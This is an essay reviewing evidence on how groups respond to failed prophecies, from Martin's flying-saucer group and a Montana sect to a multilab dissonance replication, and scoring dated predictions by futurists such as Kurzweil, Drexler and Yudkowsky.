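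The group was recruiting long before December. In April 1954 Martin wrote down instructions, which she attributed to aliens, to gather friends and share her teachings, and in May she recorded another message to spread the news without fear. Also in May, Charles Laughead publicised a message, almost certainly one of hers, in the magazine Roundhouse. Festinger and his colleagues reported that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August letter had published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of Roundhouse, with a sequel in October. The group was also planning a book. The psychologists' own notes from before the predicted date describe followers "working, pounding, and forcing" five visiting boys to accept that they were among the saved.

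Kelly also shows that the psychologists classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prediction to a visiting salesman of cemetery plots. The psychologists' book treats that visit as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses that visit to illustrate the group's recruiting technique. The difference could be defended on the grounds that the saucers had missed their first promised pick-up before the sergeant came, but that defense does not cover the messages and the magazine article from the spring.

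Recruiting stopped soon after the date, and an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw none. The group scattered in the following weeks, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught for decades as Sister Thedra and attracted new followers. Kelly went through twenty-four volumes of her teachings and found no defence of the flood prediction or of the message that had explained its failure.

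Kelly's most damaging findings about the original study are that its researchers interfered with the group. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he noted that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. When the saucers failed to arrive, Martin offered a first explanation. Riecken mocked it and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken then told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything for the cause: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back indoors and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Riecken therefore prompted the speech he took as confirmation of the theory and, very probably, the message on which the book's account of the aftermath depends.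 Another observer, Liz Williams, faked messages from aliens and helped obstruct a child-welfare inquiry into the Laugheads' home.

Not everyone accepts that this refutes the theory. In *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's article about Kelly's findings, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, agrees that there were ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruiting rather narrow. Gulyas would have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars were judging the whole theory by whether believers recruit more. Kelly answers that only belief in Martin's own prophecy counts. Festinger and his colleagues did not expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, so they could not count a continuing interest in flying saucers as belief in the flood.

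Kelly's argument about recruiting is very strong because much of its evidence comes from notes the psychologists wrote at the time. The claim that Martin recanted is weaker. Her remark to the magazine, and Laughead's suggestion in the same article that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", sound more like new interpretations of the prophecy than admissions of error. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted, and grants that members behaved for several days as if the belief were true. The group had other reasons to break up. Martin fled the state under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Because the group was small, under so much outside pressure, and included so many researchers, we can learn very little from it about what believers do when left alone.

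### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Balch and colleagues studied the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a breakaway sect based in Missoula, Montana, which probably never had more than 200 members. Its founder, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and later that Halley's comet would hit the earth in 1986. A follower, Neal Chase, made eighteen more predictions in the 1990s, most of them about a nuclear bomb in New York City. The sect had twenty failed predictions in about fifteen years. Between 1980 and 1996 the researchers carried out four participant-observer studies and 47 formal interviews with members, and also interviewed people who had left. On the night of 29 April 1980, Balch and two students sat in the fallout shelters with the believers.

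The 1980 date suited Festinger's theory unusually well, meeting all five of his conditions for recruiting to increase after a failed prophecy. Jensen had predicted the time to the minute, and members had built and stocked shelters, written pamphlets and books, and handed out thousands of leaflets about preparing for nuclear war. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen told them to teach as they never had before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruiting, which had been vigorous, stopped altogether instead of increasing as the theory predicts, and attendance fell sharply.

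No members left until six months after the predicted date, and those who did leave usually blamed quarrels over doctrine or personal conflicts. Those who stayed said that Noah had also predicted the flood several times before it came, and that the date had been a test.

Jensen and Chase behaved much more as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they issued press releases, gave interviews and urged their followers to recruit. They made seven types of excuse: the prediction had come true spiritually, it had come true physically in an unexpected form, they had miscalculated the date, it had been a prediction and not a prophecy, they had a duty to warn the public even when unsure, God had granted a reprieve, or God had been testing the members' faith.

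Chase predicted that New York would be bombed on 29 November 1992. When terrorists exploded an ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center on 26 February 1993, he cited a Bible verse about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", declared that a season was three months, and counted the prediction as correct. After five more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record". Someone who can choose afterwards which event counts, how far to move the date and which verse justifies the move will find a match in most years' news.

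Over time, members began to use their excuses for past failures as disclaimers before new dates. Before the comet was due in 1986, ordinary members were already suggesting that the date might be another test, or that Jensen was only a man and could be wrong. They built no shelters this time, and the morning after the date they went to work as usual. Jensen and Chase began issuing their own disclaimers only in 1993. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still put much weight on the dates. "I think we're immune to it now," said a former vice president of the group's council. The others still believed in Jensen's mission, but they had moved their energy into choirs, a public-access television show and the twelve-person council, which met under formal rules of order.

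Dissonance can account for some of this, since people who commit less to a date have less to explain when it passes. But concern for their reputations may explain the leaders' behaviour equally well, because Jensen and Chase had publicly put their names to the predictions, while ordinary members could stop mentioning the comet without embarrassment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another mechanism in a 2007 essay on the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs, which drew on *When Prophecy Fails*. He argued that when a prophecy fails, the doubters leave first, so the group's average conviction rises even if no individual becomes more certain. The Montana sect does not fit this well, because members who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take the later dates seriously.

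### How often groups survive

Long before Kelly opened the archive, most scholars of new religions had rejected Festinger's claim about recruiting, but they agreed with him that groups usually outlast a failed prophecy. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) writes that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He argues that members see the prediction as one part of a large body of beliefs, rituals and friendships, and that the other parts can hold the group together when the prediction fails. Outsiders, in his account, think the group exists because of its prediction.

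Melton describes two processes. In spiritualization, believers decide that the predicted event did happen, but invisibly. Hiram Edson, a follower of the preacher William Miller, waited in his barn with other believers for Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The next day Edson concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary on that date instead of leaving the sanctuary for earth. This interpretation preserved the predicted date, and no observation could contradict it. It became part of the foundation of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which has millions of members. In reaffirmation, believers turn to one another and repair the group. About 135 members of a Pentecostal church spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" Jane Hardyck and Marcia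 Braden reported in 1962 that the members made no extra effort to recruit outsiders.

In a 1999 review of the field, the sociologist Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group because so many of its members were covert researchers. He also thought Festinger had overrated the importance of recruiting. He still concluded that the record supported the prediction that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy".

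Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this consensus is wrong and that survivorship bias helped produce it. A group that collapses within weeks leaves few documents and nobody to interview. Suppose 70 of 100 groups collapse after a failed prophecy, and scholars hear of 10% of those groups but 90% of the 30 that survive. They will know of 7 collapses and 27 survivals, so the published record will show a survival rate of 79% when the true rate is 30%.

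Kelly also re-examined the published cases and found that, even without allowing for this bias, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Of five groups that Melton counted as survivors, two fell apart at once, including Martin's, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson's list of survivors included a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although according to his source it no longer existed.

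These corrections seriously weaken the claim that groups usually survive. It is harder to establish that failed prophecies are fatal, as Kelly's title has it, because small groups with unusual beliefs often break up anyway. Kelly's archival paper cites a historian's finding that some local flying-saucer clubs of the period lasted no more than a few months. Showing that a failed date breaks groups up would require comparing them with similar groups of the same age that never set one. The two sides also mean different things by survival. The Montana sect counts as a survivor because it was still meeting in 1996, but almost nobody in it still cared about the dates. The Pentecostal group's reported unity covers only the weeks after its members left their shelters, which is too short a time to show whether the group survived.

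Kelly found that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted source of authority, such as an interpretation of the Bible, than if they relied on a personal revelation or on a leader who claims to be divine or psychic. This could explain some of the variation. It is probably because a Millerite could decide that Miller had misread scripture and still trust scripture, whereas Martin's followers could rely only on the messages that had just proved wrong. Chase made the same defense when he said, "We can't be false prophets because we don't claim to be prophets."

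### Dissonance in the laboratory

If the most famous field study is unreliable, support for the theory has to come from elsewhere. Psychologists have tested it mainly by getting people to argue against their own opinions. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. A student ordered to write the essay can attribute the conflict between essay and opinion to the order, but one who freely agreed lacks that excuse and may reduce the discomfort by shifting their opinion towards the essay. The theory therefore predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more.

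*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this so far, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It was modelled on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with thirty participants. Experimenters told some students to write in favour of an unpopular policy, usually a rise in fees. They asked others to write the same argument but reminded them that they were free to decline. A third group, also free to decline, wrote about other issues the university might look into.

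Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. On average, students who wrote for the policy moved towards it by 1.00 point if they had a choice and 0.97 if they did not. Students who wrote about something else moved by 0.47. In standard units, the effect of choice on opinions after the essay was practically zero (−0.03), and the effect of arguing for the policy was small (0.26).

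Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of writing the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis". That may overstate the evidence, because students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. Those who wrote against their own views reported more discomfort and conflict than the comparison group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who had a choice and wrote for the policy, those who felt worst liked it least afterward. If people change their minds to escape discomfort, one would expect something closer to the reverse.

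Three commentaries followed. *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt rather than by the instructions each had received. Among students who argued against their own views, only those who felt free changed their opinions, as the original theory predicts. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime researchers on dissonance, pointed out that the students who had received orders still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so the experiment may never have created a real lack of choice. Wilson Cyrus-Lai and colleagues were more sympathetic to the replication, noting that the usual excuses for failed replications, such as differences between laboratories or a lack of expertise, have little evidence behind them.

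*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) answered that Pauer's result is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may both feel less free when they write against them and be less likely to change them. In response to the Harmon-Joneses' objection, the paper noted that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom among participants who were supposed to have little, yet were still presented as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 earlier experiments of this kind and found an average of about 17 people per condition. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86, and none of the experiments had that many. They agree that one failed replication does not disprove the theory, since they tested only one of several methods.

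Harmon-Jones also cites, in defence of the theory, a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson on how people respond to information that contradicts a religious belief they have just stated. That situation is much closer to a failed prophecy than writing an essay about fees is. Defenders also stress that the theory never predicted that belief would grow after every failure or last forever. Both points are fair, but dissonance is still only a possible reason for clinging to a belief after a failure, and we can't assume it is the cause. The essay result may be more useful for understanding futurists, who wrote a great deal in favour of their expectations. Arguing for a position appears to shift people's own views slightly towards it, whether or not they had a choice about arguing for it.

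### Futurists and the five conditions

The table applies Festinger's conditions to the sect's first date, to Vernor Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and to the warning that superintelligence would be dangerous if anyone built it.

| Condition | Sect's date, 29 April 1980 | Vinge's singularity forecast | Undated AI warning |
|---|---|---|---|
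| Deep conviction | Yes | Partly: he would be "surprised" to be wrong | Yes, for many in the early AI-risk community |
| Actions that are hard to undo | Yes: shelters and public warnings | Few that depended on his dates | Yes: careers and institutes |
| Specific enough to refute | Yes, to the minute | The dates are; the event is less so | No |
| Undeniable evidence of failure | Yes, that day | Impossible before the end of 2030 | No: nobody has built the machine |
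| Support of fellow believers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the sect meets all five. Vinge's forecast could resemble a failed prophecy if the predicted event hasn't happened by 2031, but few people will have staked much on his dates. Some other singularity forecasts had earlier deadlines that passed unfulfilled. Most of them still lack the commitment, since Extropians who expected uploading by 2020 did not usually sell their houses in anticipation.

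The undated warning fails the test for a more basic reason. Nobody has met the warning's condition, so its supporters have had no failure to explain away. Festinger thought Martin's followers were responding to dissonance over a missed date, but that cannot explain why members of the early AI-risk community kept their beliefs from 2000 to 2015. They may still have felt other dissonance, for example when a respected colleague rejected the argument they had devoted their careers to.

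The comparison is also imperfect because nuclear war did not come closer each time Jensen or Chase named a date, whereas AI has become far more capable. Chase would have said that the World Trade Center bomb was the same sort of progress. The difference is whether people said beforehand what would count as progress. Someone who wrote in 2005 that machines would be doing advanced mathematics by the 2020s can fairly claim a success, but people who predicted a post-scarcity paradise, or that such machines would be uncontrollable, cannot claim that success for their own predictions.

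Futurists can reply to this comparison that an argued forecast is not a revelation. A believer accepts a revelation because of its source. A sceptic can check the premises of a forecast like Vinge's, such as continued growth in computing power, one at a time without trusting Vinge, who also named signs that would show before the deadline that he was wrong. If the forecast fails, others can look for the faulty premise, correct it and keep the rest. By that standard, keeping a modified version of a belief after a missed date is sometimes right.

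The reply is a good one, but the Montana sect also made it. Jensen and Chase insisted that their dates were predictions based on research and logic, and therefore subject to human error. Chase even offered evidence, including a comet's approach and a lunar eclipse, which anyone could confirm in an almanac. But he had no reason that outsiders could criticize for expecting a bomb to follow an eclipse, and calling a claim a forecast doesn't supply one.

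Someone who admits to being fallible should become less confident with each failure, but Chase announced a perfect record. He argued that he had to warn people even when he was unsure. That is a respectable argument for a weather forecaster, who may be right to warn of a storm that has only a 10% chance of arriving, but the warnings then have to come true about as often as stated. If each of the sect's twenty dates had a 10% chance of being right, and the dates were independent, the chance of all twenty failing would be about 12%, so that result would not be very surprising. If each date had a 50% chance, the chance of twenty misses would be about one in a million. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether a forecaster was cautious and unlucky or was never tracking the evidence.

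## How the futurists' own predictions turned out

The Montana sect set twenty dates, which anyone could check. Nobody kept a similar list of the futurists' forecasts while they were making them. In March 2001 Randy Smith, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, wrote that he would like to see all of its failed predictions in one place. He had tried to collect them himself but gave up because searching the archive took too long. GBurch1 (2001), who answered him, had written down some personal predictions three years earlier. Researchers and volunteers have since scored many of the futurists' dated predictions.

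### Always twenty years away

Charles Platt complained to Vernor Vinge that enthusiasts had been promising AI for thirty years. Testing that complaint requires comparing the dates people predicted with the years in which they made the predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in 2012. Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and counted how many years after the prediction it fell.

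The most common prediction was about twenty years ahead, with 34 of the 95 falling between 16 and 25 years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. These showed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the date during the researcher's career.

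Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the "expert authority" column, which marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, as a list of experts. They therefore counted an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

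When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups did differ. For predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2030 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The groups had only 6 to 16 members each, so these figures are rough. They also don't show whether AGI researchers knew something their colleagues didn't, or whether optimists were more likely to go into AGI research. Armstrong redid his analysis with the new groups and still found that all of them except "everyone else" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

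AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 predictions. The group removed duplicates, survey results and statements that were not really about general AI, and added some predictions that the original had missed. It then calculated the correlation between the year of each prediction and the number of years until the forecaster expected general AI. If everyone had predicted the same year, say 2035, the wait would have been 50 years for a prediction made in 1985 and 25 for one made in 2010, and the correlation would have been −1. The actual correlation was 0.13, so forecasters as a group did not predict shorter waits as time passed. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest. In all six, the wait was shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

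This pattern could arise because people postponed their dates, but it could also arise without anyone changing a date, if a different person predicted each year that AI was twenty years away. The second explanation is fairly plausible, because people who expect AI in twenty years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in two hundred. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. The cleaned data can't show which explanation is right, because AI Impacts removed repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years. Most of the remaining predictions were also made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

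Kurzweil has repeated his predictions for decades, so we can check whether he has moved their dates. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He has kept to that year, so the wait he predicts has shrunk from thirty years in 1999 to three. He has moved his date for life extension, however. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people could in principle keep ahead of death from old age. By 2016, fifteen years later, he expected this around 2029, having moved the date by about eighteen years.

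### Rescue just in time

A more personal accusation is that people expect a technology to save them from death shortly before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the writer Joel Garreau and Pattie Maes of MIT, who had noticed the pattern in the dates her colleagues predicted for the singularity.

FM-2030 is a clear example of the law. According to Gizmodo, he chose his name because he was convinced he would live to see 2030, when he would turn 100. In 1981 he wrote that life expectancy would be indefinite by around 2010, when he would have been about 80. He died in 2000, aged 69.

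Larger samples do not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. If people set their dates by their own lifespans, this correlation should be strongly negative, because a seventy-year-old would predict far fewer years than a thirty-year-old. It was practically zero (−0.017).

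A weaker version of the law holds, since many forecasters did predict AI within their own lifetimes. This isn't very damning, because someone who predicts AI in twenty years will usually live to see it. Young and old forecasters did this alike, which suggests that fear of death did not determine their dates. The evidence also covers only AI, and many of the researchers in the collection never expected AI to rescue them from anything. It is therefore of little use for judging predictions about life extension, where the wish to live long enough is much more direct. Cryonicists have less reason to bend their dates than other believers in life extension, because they hope to be preserved until the technology arrives.

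### Forecasts about bodies and matter

In 1995 the magazine *Extropy* asked seven people to predict when various technologies would arrive, from indefinite lifespans to machines that would consume asteroids to reproduce. According to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*, they were Eric Drexler, Max More, FM-2030, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the Alcor president Stephen Bridge, and the programmers Mark Miller and Nick Szabo. A later comparison ranked Drexler's predictions last. By his dates, 2026 should have complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

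None of Drexler's four predictions came true, but this is probably closer to one error than to four independent ones. He expected assemblers to make the other three possible, so if assemblers were late, the rest would be late too. For the same reason, if assemblers had arrived in 2015 and the other three had followed, he would have deserved less than four times the credit for a single correct prediction.

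One of Drexler's defenders has suggested that if all of this happens in the next thirty years, Drexler will have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would be mostly a success. That is a reasonable way to judge whether he understood what physics allows, but it is much too generous for scoring dates. A thirty-year forecast could not fail until sixty years had passed, and few forecasters would live to see their results. A critic in the same discussion offered to eat a hat if more than one of the four arrived within those thirty years.

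Drexler also made a successful prediction about hypertext. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he expected a worldwide system of documents linked across computers to be available within a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. Hanson and Miller both worked on Xanadu, an earlier hypertext project, and Hanson has cited its members' foresight about the Web as proof that people can forecast the distant future. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) finds this overstated, since nearly all of Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and most were estimates of simple numbers. The hypertext forecasters were also writing the kind of software they predicted, an advantage Drexler lacked with assemblers.

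But working in a field does not always help. In 1988 the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who had spent most of a decade in clinical medicine, and the physician Steve Harris wrote an account in the magazine *Cryonics* of what medicine would be like in 2008. They began by making fun of a 1967 list that had suggested suspended animation by 2000, then gave their own forecasts. They predicted that by the late 1990s ambulances would carry a computer that could diagnose and treat patients, and emergency rooms would have "death reversal units" to revive people whose hearts had stopped for up to an hour. They also expected effective treatments for most autoimmune diseases and a vaccine against tooth decay in the same decade. Organs for transplant, they thought, would keep for two or three weeks in the cold.

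In 2008 surgeons still had hours, not weeks, to transplant a heart. In 2012 a reader who went through the whole forecast judged that Darwin and Harris had been right about rising costs, partly right about diagnosis and fairly wrong about everything else. This verdict may be a little harsh, though nobody seems to have counted the correct predictions. Darwin and Harris had predicted that chemists would design antiviral drugs from the structure of a microbe's enzymes, and by 2008 doctors were prescribing such drugs for HIV and influenza. They also expected surgeons to operate much more through small openings with cameras and fine instruments, which happened quickly.

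Darwin judged his own forecast harshly. He recalled that while writing it he had kept telling himself that "almost none of this stuff is going to happen in 20 years", but he had to come up with something. He thought his worst predictions were about reviving the brain after the heart stops, which was his specialty and the area where he had tried hardest to be realistic. By 1999 he and his colleagues could revive dogs without brain damage after their hearts had stopped for sixteen minutes, but thirteen years later, he wrote, doctors still had no approved drug for that kind of injury.

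He blamed the cost of trials, lawsuits and regulation more than the science. Many of the things he had predicted did work in a laboratory by about 2000. But Darwin and Harris had said in the original article that medicine would move slowly because the public does not forgive its mistakes. They knew about the delay and still didn't allow enough time for it.

### One list, two scores

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are the best to score because he made so many and tied them to particular years. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and later. Wikipedia (2018) reports that he counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they were likely to come true within a few years. He rated three as partly correct, two as about ten years off, and one, which he described as a joke, as wrong.

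Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade each of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and used the spread of their grades to measure how far they disagreed. In the first round, *Assessing Kurzweil*, the predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reported considerably worse results, with 12% true, 52% false and the rest somewhere in between.

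Press articles repeated another count, according to which 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or 86% in all. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one article had cited for this figure and put the accuracy at 7%.

| Who scored | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 82% entirely correct, 94% with "essentially correct" |
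| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2009 | About half right |
| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2019 | 12% true, 52% false |
| The count in the press | 147 since the 1990s | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Dan Luu | The Wikipedia list cited for the 86% | 7% correct |

The gap between 86% and 7% is too wide to be explained by a few hard cases. Some of it comes from Kurzweil reading ambiguous clauses in his own favour. He tended to count a technology as being in common use if it existed in a laboratory or as a product that few people bought. Counting late predictions as correct also widens the gap. If a forecaster can count a prediction for 2009 as correct because it should come true by 2012, the prediction is no longer being tested against its date.

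Even honest scorers have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though his main prediction was wrong. Splitting a passage into small claims raises the score of a writer who mixes bold predictions with safe ones. It can also lower a writer's score, because one mistaken belief about computer chips may appear in ten sentences and be counted as ten errors.

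He predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and lovers. Few people did in 2019, so a strict judge could have called the prediction false then, but by 2026 it had plainly come true. He also predicted that by 2019 people would mainly use computers through three-dimensional displays in glasses and contact lenses, which still has not happened.

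### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts, published when he was about twenty, matter more than most because his institute and his arguments shaped the early AI-risk community. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and reported Drexler's rough date as 2013. He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and might destroy the planet. In the same period, he gave his most realistic dates as 2020 for a self-improving AI and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. In a 2001 text, the Singularity Institute predicted that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

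The nanotechnology dates failed completely. The institute did not build such an AI in 2008, in 2010 or at any other time.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected these examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel was criticizing the habit of adopting Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk because of his reputation for foresight. He argued that Yudkowsky had already been confident, and wrong, that one technology would kill everyone within a decade or so, and might be making the same kind of mistake about AI. Garfinkel admitted to choosing examples that counted against Yudkowsky, to balance a reputation built on favorable ones.

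Yudkowsky's defenders answered that it was unfair to hold a middle-aged man to what he wrote at twenty. He had disowned this work long before Garfinkel wrote. He tells visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. He has also defended his later record. He says he came off better than Hanson in their debate about how suddenly AI would improve, and that his early judgment of AGI's importance has held up better than that of the first effective altruists outside his influence. He also credits others, including Demis Hassabis for predicting that deep learning would work at all.

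Yudkowsky publicly disavowed his early work, which counts somewhat in his favor, whereas Neal Chase claimed a perfect record after a string of failures. But the disowned forecasts are still part of Yudkowsky's record, and he may have noticed the mistake without changing the habit behind it. In 2001 he was confident that a small group with the right ideas would build the decisive AI, and he still took that possibility seriously in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Instead, large companies spent billions of dollars on it. He was right that AI would matter enormously, which few people outside his circle believed in 2001. Garfinkel's argument is a stronger case against deferring to Yudkowsky on dates and probabilities than against reading his arguments.

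### A harsh verdict and a mild one

In 2022 Luu and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, each examined how accurate past futurists had been, to judge how far to trust people planning for the distant future. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid hand-picking them. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, had been too vague to score. Luu thought the bad forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only slightly, and did not study their errors. Luu had to go outside the list to find people who had done well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, which Luu attributed to deep knowledge of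 the software industry. The economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims.

On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky looked at predictions that science-fiction writers had made 30 and often 50 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including many that were far from obvious, and Robert Heinlein got closer to 35%. Karnofsky concluded that the writers' record looked "fine".

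The choice of people explains part of this disagreement. Luu chose futurists for their fame so that the selection wouldn't depend on whether they were right, but it still depended on how extreme they were. Hanson explained why to the Extropians in 1998, in *The Problem with Futurism*. Readers expect visionaries to exaggerate, so reporters passed over Max More when he said moderate things, while academics who wanted to look sound understated how much would change. If that is right, people have to make the sort of prediction that fails to become famous as futurists. Asimov was already famous for his stories and had less need of startling forecasts. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, which favors people who were right because they tend to be remembered.

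The two also had different standards for a good score. How impressive it is to get half the predictions right depends on how surprising they were at the time. Caplan's perfect score mostly shows that he is good at choosing opponents. A fairer test would estimate how often an informed contemporary would have agreed with each prediction, then score the forecaster only on the claims where they differed. Karnofsky made some allowance for surprise but did not measure it.

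Professional futurists have their own objection to these tests. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, distinguishes predictions, which say that something will or will not happen by a date, from forecasts, which say how likely it is. By that standard, a single miss does not necessarily count against a forecaster, but this defence helps the futurists less because they did not write down probabilities, and Kurzweil, for example, described 2019 in the present tense.

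Karnofsky added that comparing these writers with people who forecast AI today is in many ways unfair, because the writers put much less work into their forecasts. More work probably helps if it includes learning about one's mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on expert judgment and found that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Forecasters have neither repetition nor quick feedback when they predict the arrival of a machine that nobody has built. They can partly make up for this by also making shorter-term predictions, as Kurzweil did.

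*Futurism's Track Record*, based on wide reading in the history of technology, takes a position between these two. It concludes that futurists have usually judged feasibility better than the respectable opinion of their time but have often been too optimistic about dates, and that nobody has been much good at predicting social effects. That fits Drexler's predictions about hypertext and Darwin's about laparoscopic surgery, and it would explain why Luu found so few successes among dated predictions. It's less help with assemblers, because people still disagree about whether they are feasible, and futurists' general record can't settle that until someone builds one or shows that it cannot work.

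### What had arrived by the end of 2026

The accuracy of these forecasts varied greatly by field, which an overall percentage hides. The table includes forecasts that were important to these communities. They are not a random sample, so the number of hits doesn't measure the futurists' overall accuracy, but the differences between fields are clear.

| Expectation | Who, and by when | December 2026 |
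|---|---|---|
| Worldwide hypertext | Drexler (1986): within a decade | Arrived on time |
| Relationships with automated companions | Kurzweil (1999): 2019 | Arrived, a few years late |
| AI beyond human intelligence | Good (1965): probably by 2000; Singularity Institute (2001): probably 2008 or 2010; Vinge (1993): 2005 to 2030 | Good and the institute missed; Vinge has four years left |
| Molecular assemblers | Yudkowsky (1999): 2010; Drexler (1993): about 2015 | Have not arrived |
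| Indefinite lifespans | FM-2030 (1981): about 2010; Kurzweil (2001): about 2011 | Have not arrived |
| Cryonic revival and uploading | Drexler (1995): by 2026 | Have not arrived |

An older set of predictions shows the same difference between fields. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technologies they thought very likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later had eight people grade the predictions on a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half to be good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Human hibernation was among the worst predictions. Kahn and Wiener were military and policy analysts with no tie to cryonics, so the difference is not limited to transhumanists' predictions.

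Computing is easier to forecast partly because sales of each generation of chips financed the next, and because an engineer can test a program in an afternoon. Whatever worked in Darwin's dogs needed years of trials before anyone could use it. Molecular assemblers had no customers and received little of the public money that went to nanotechnology.

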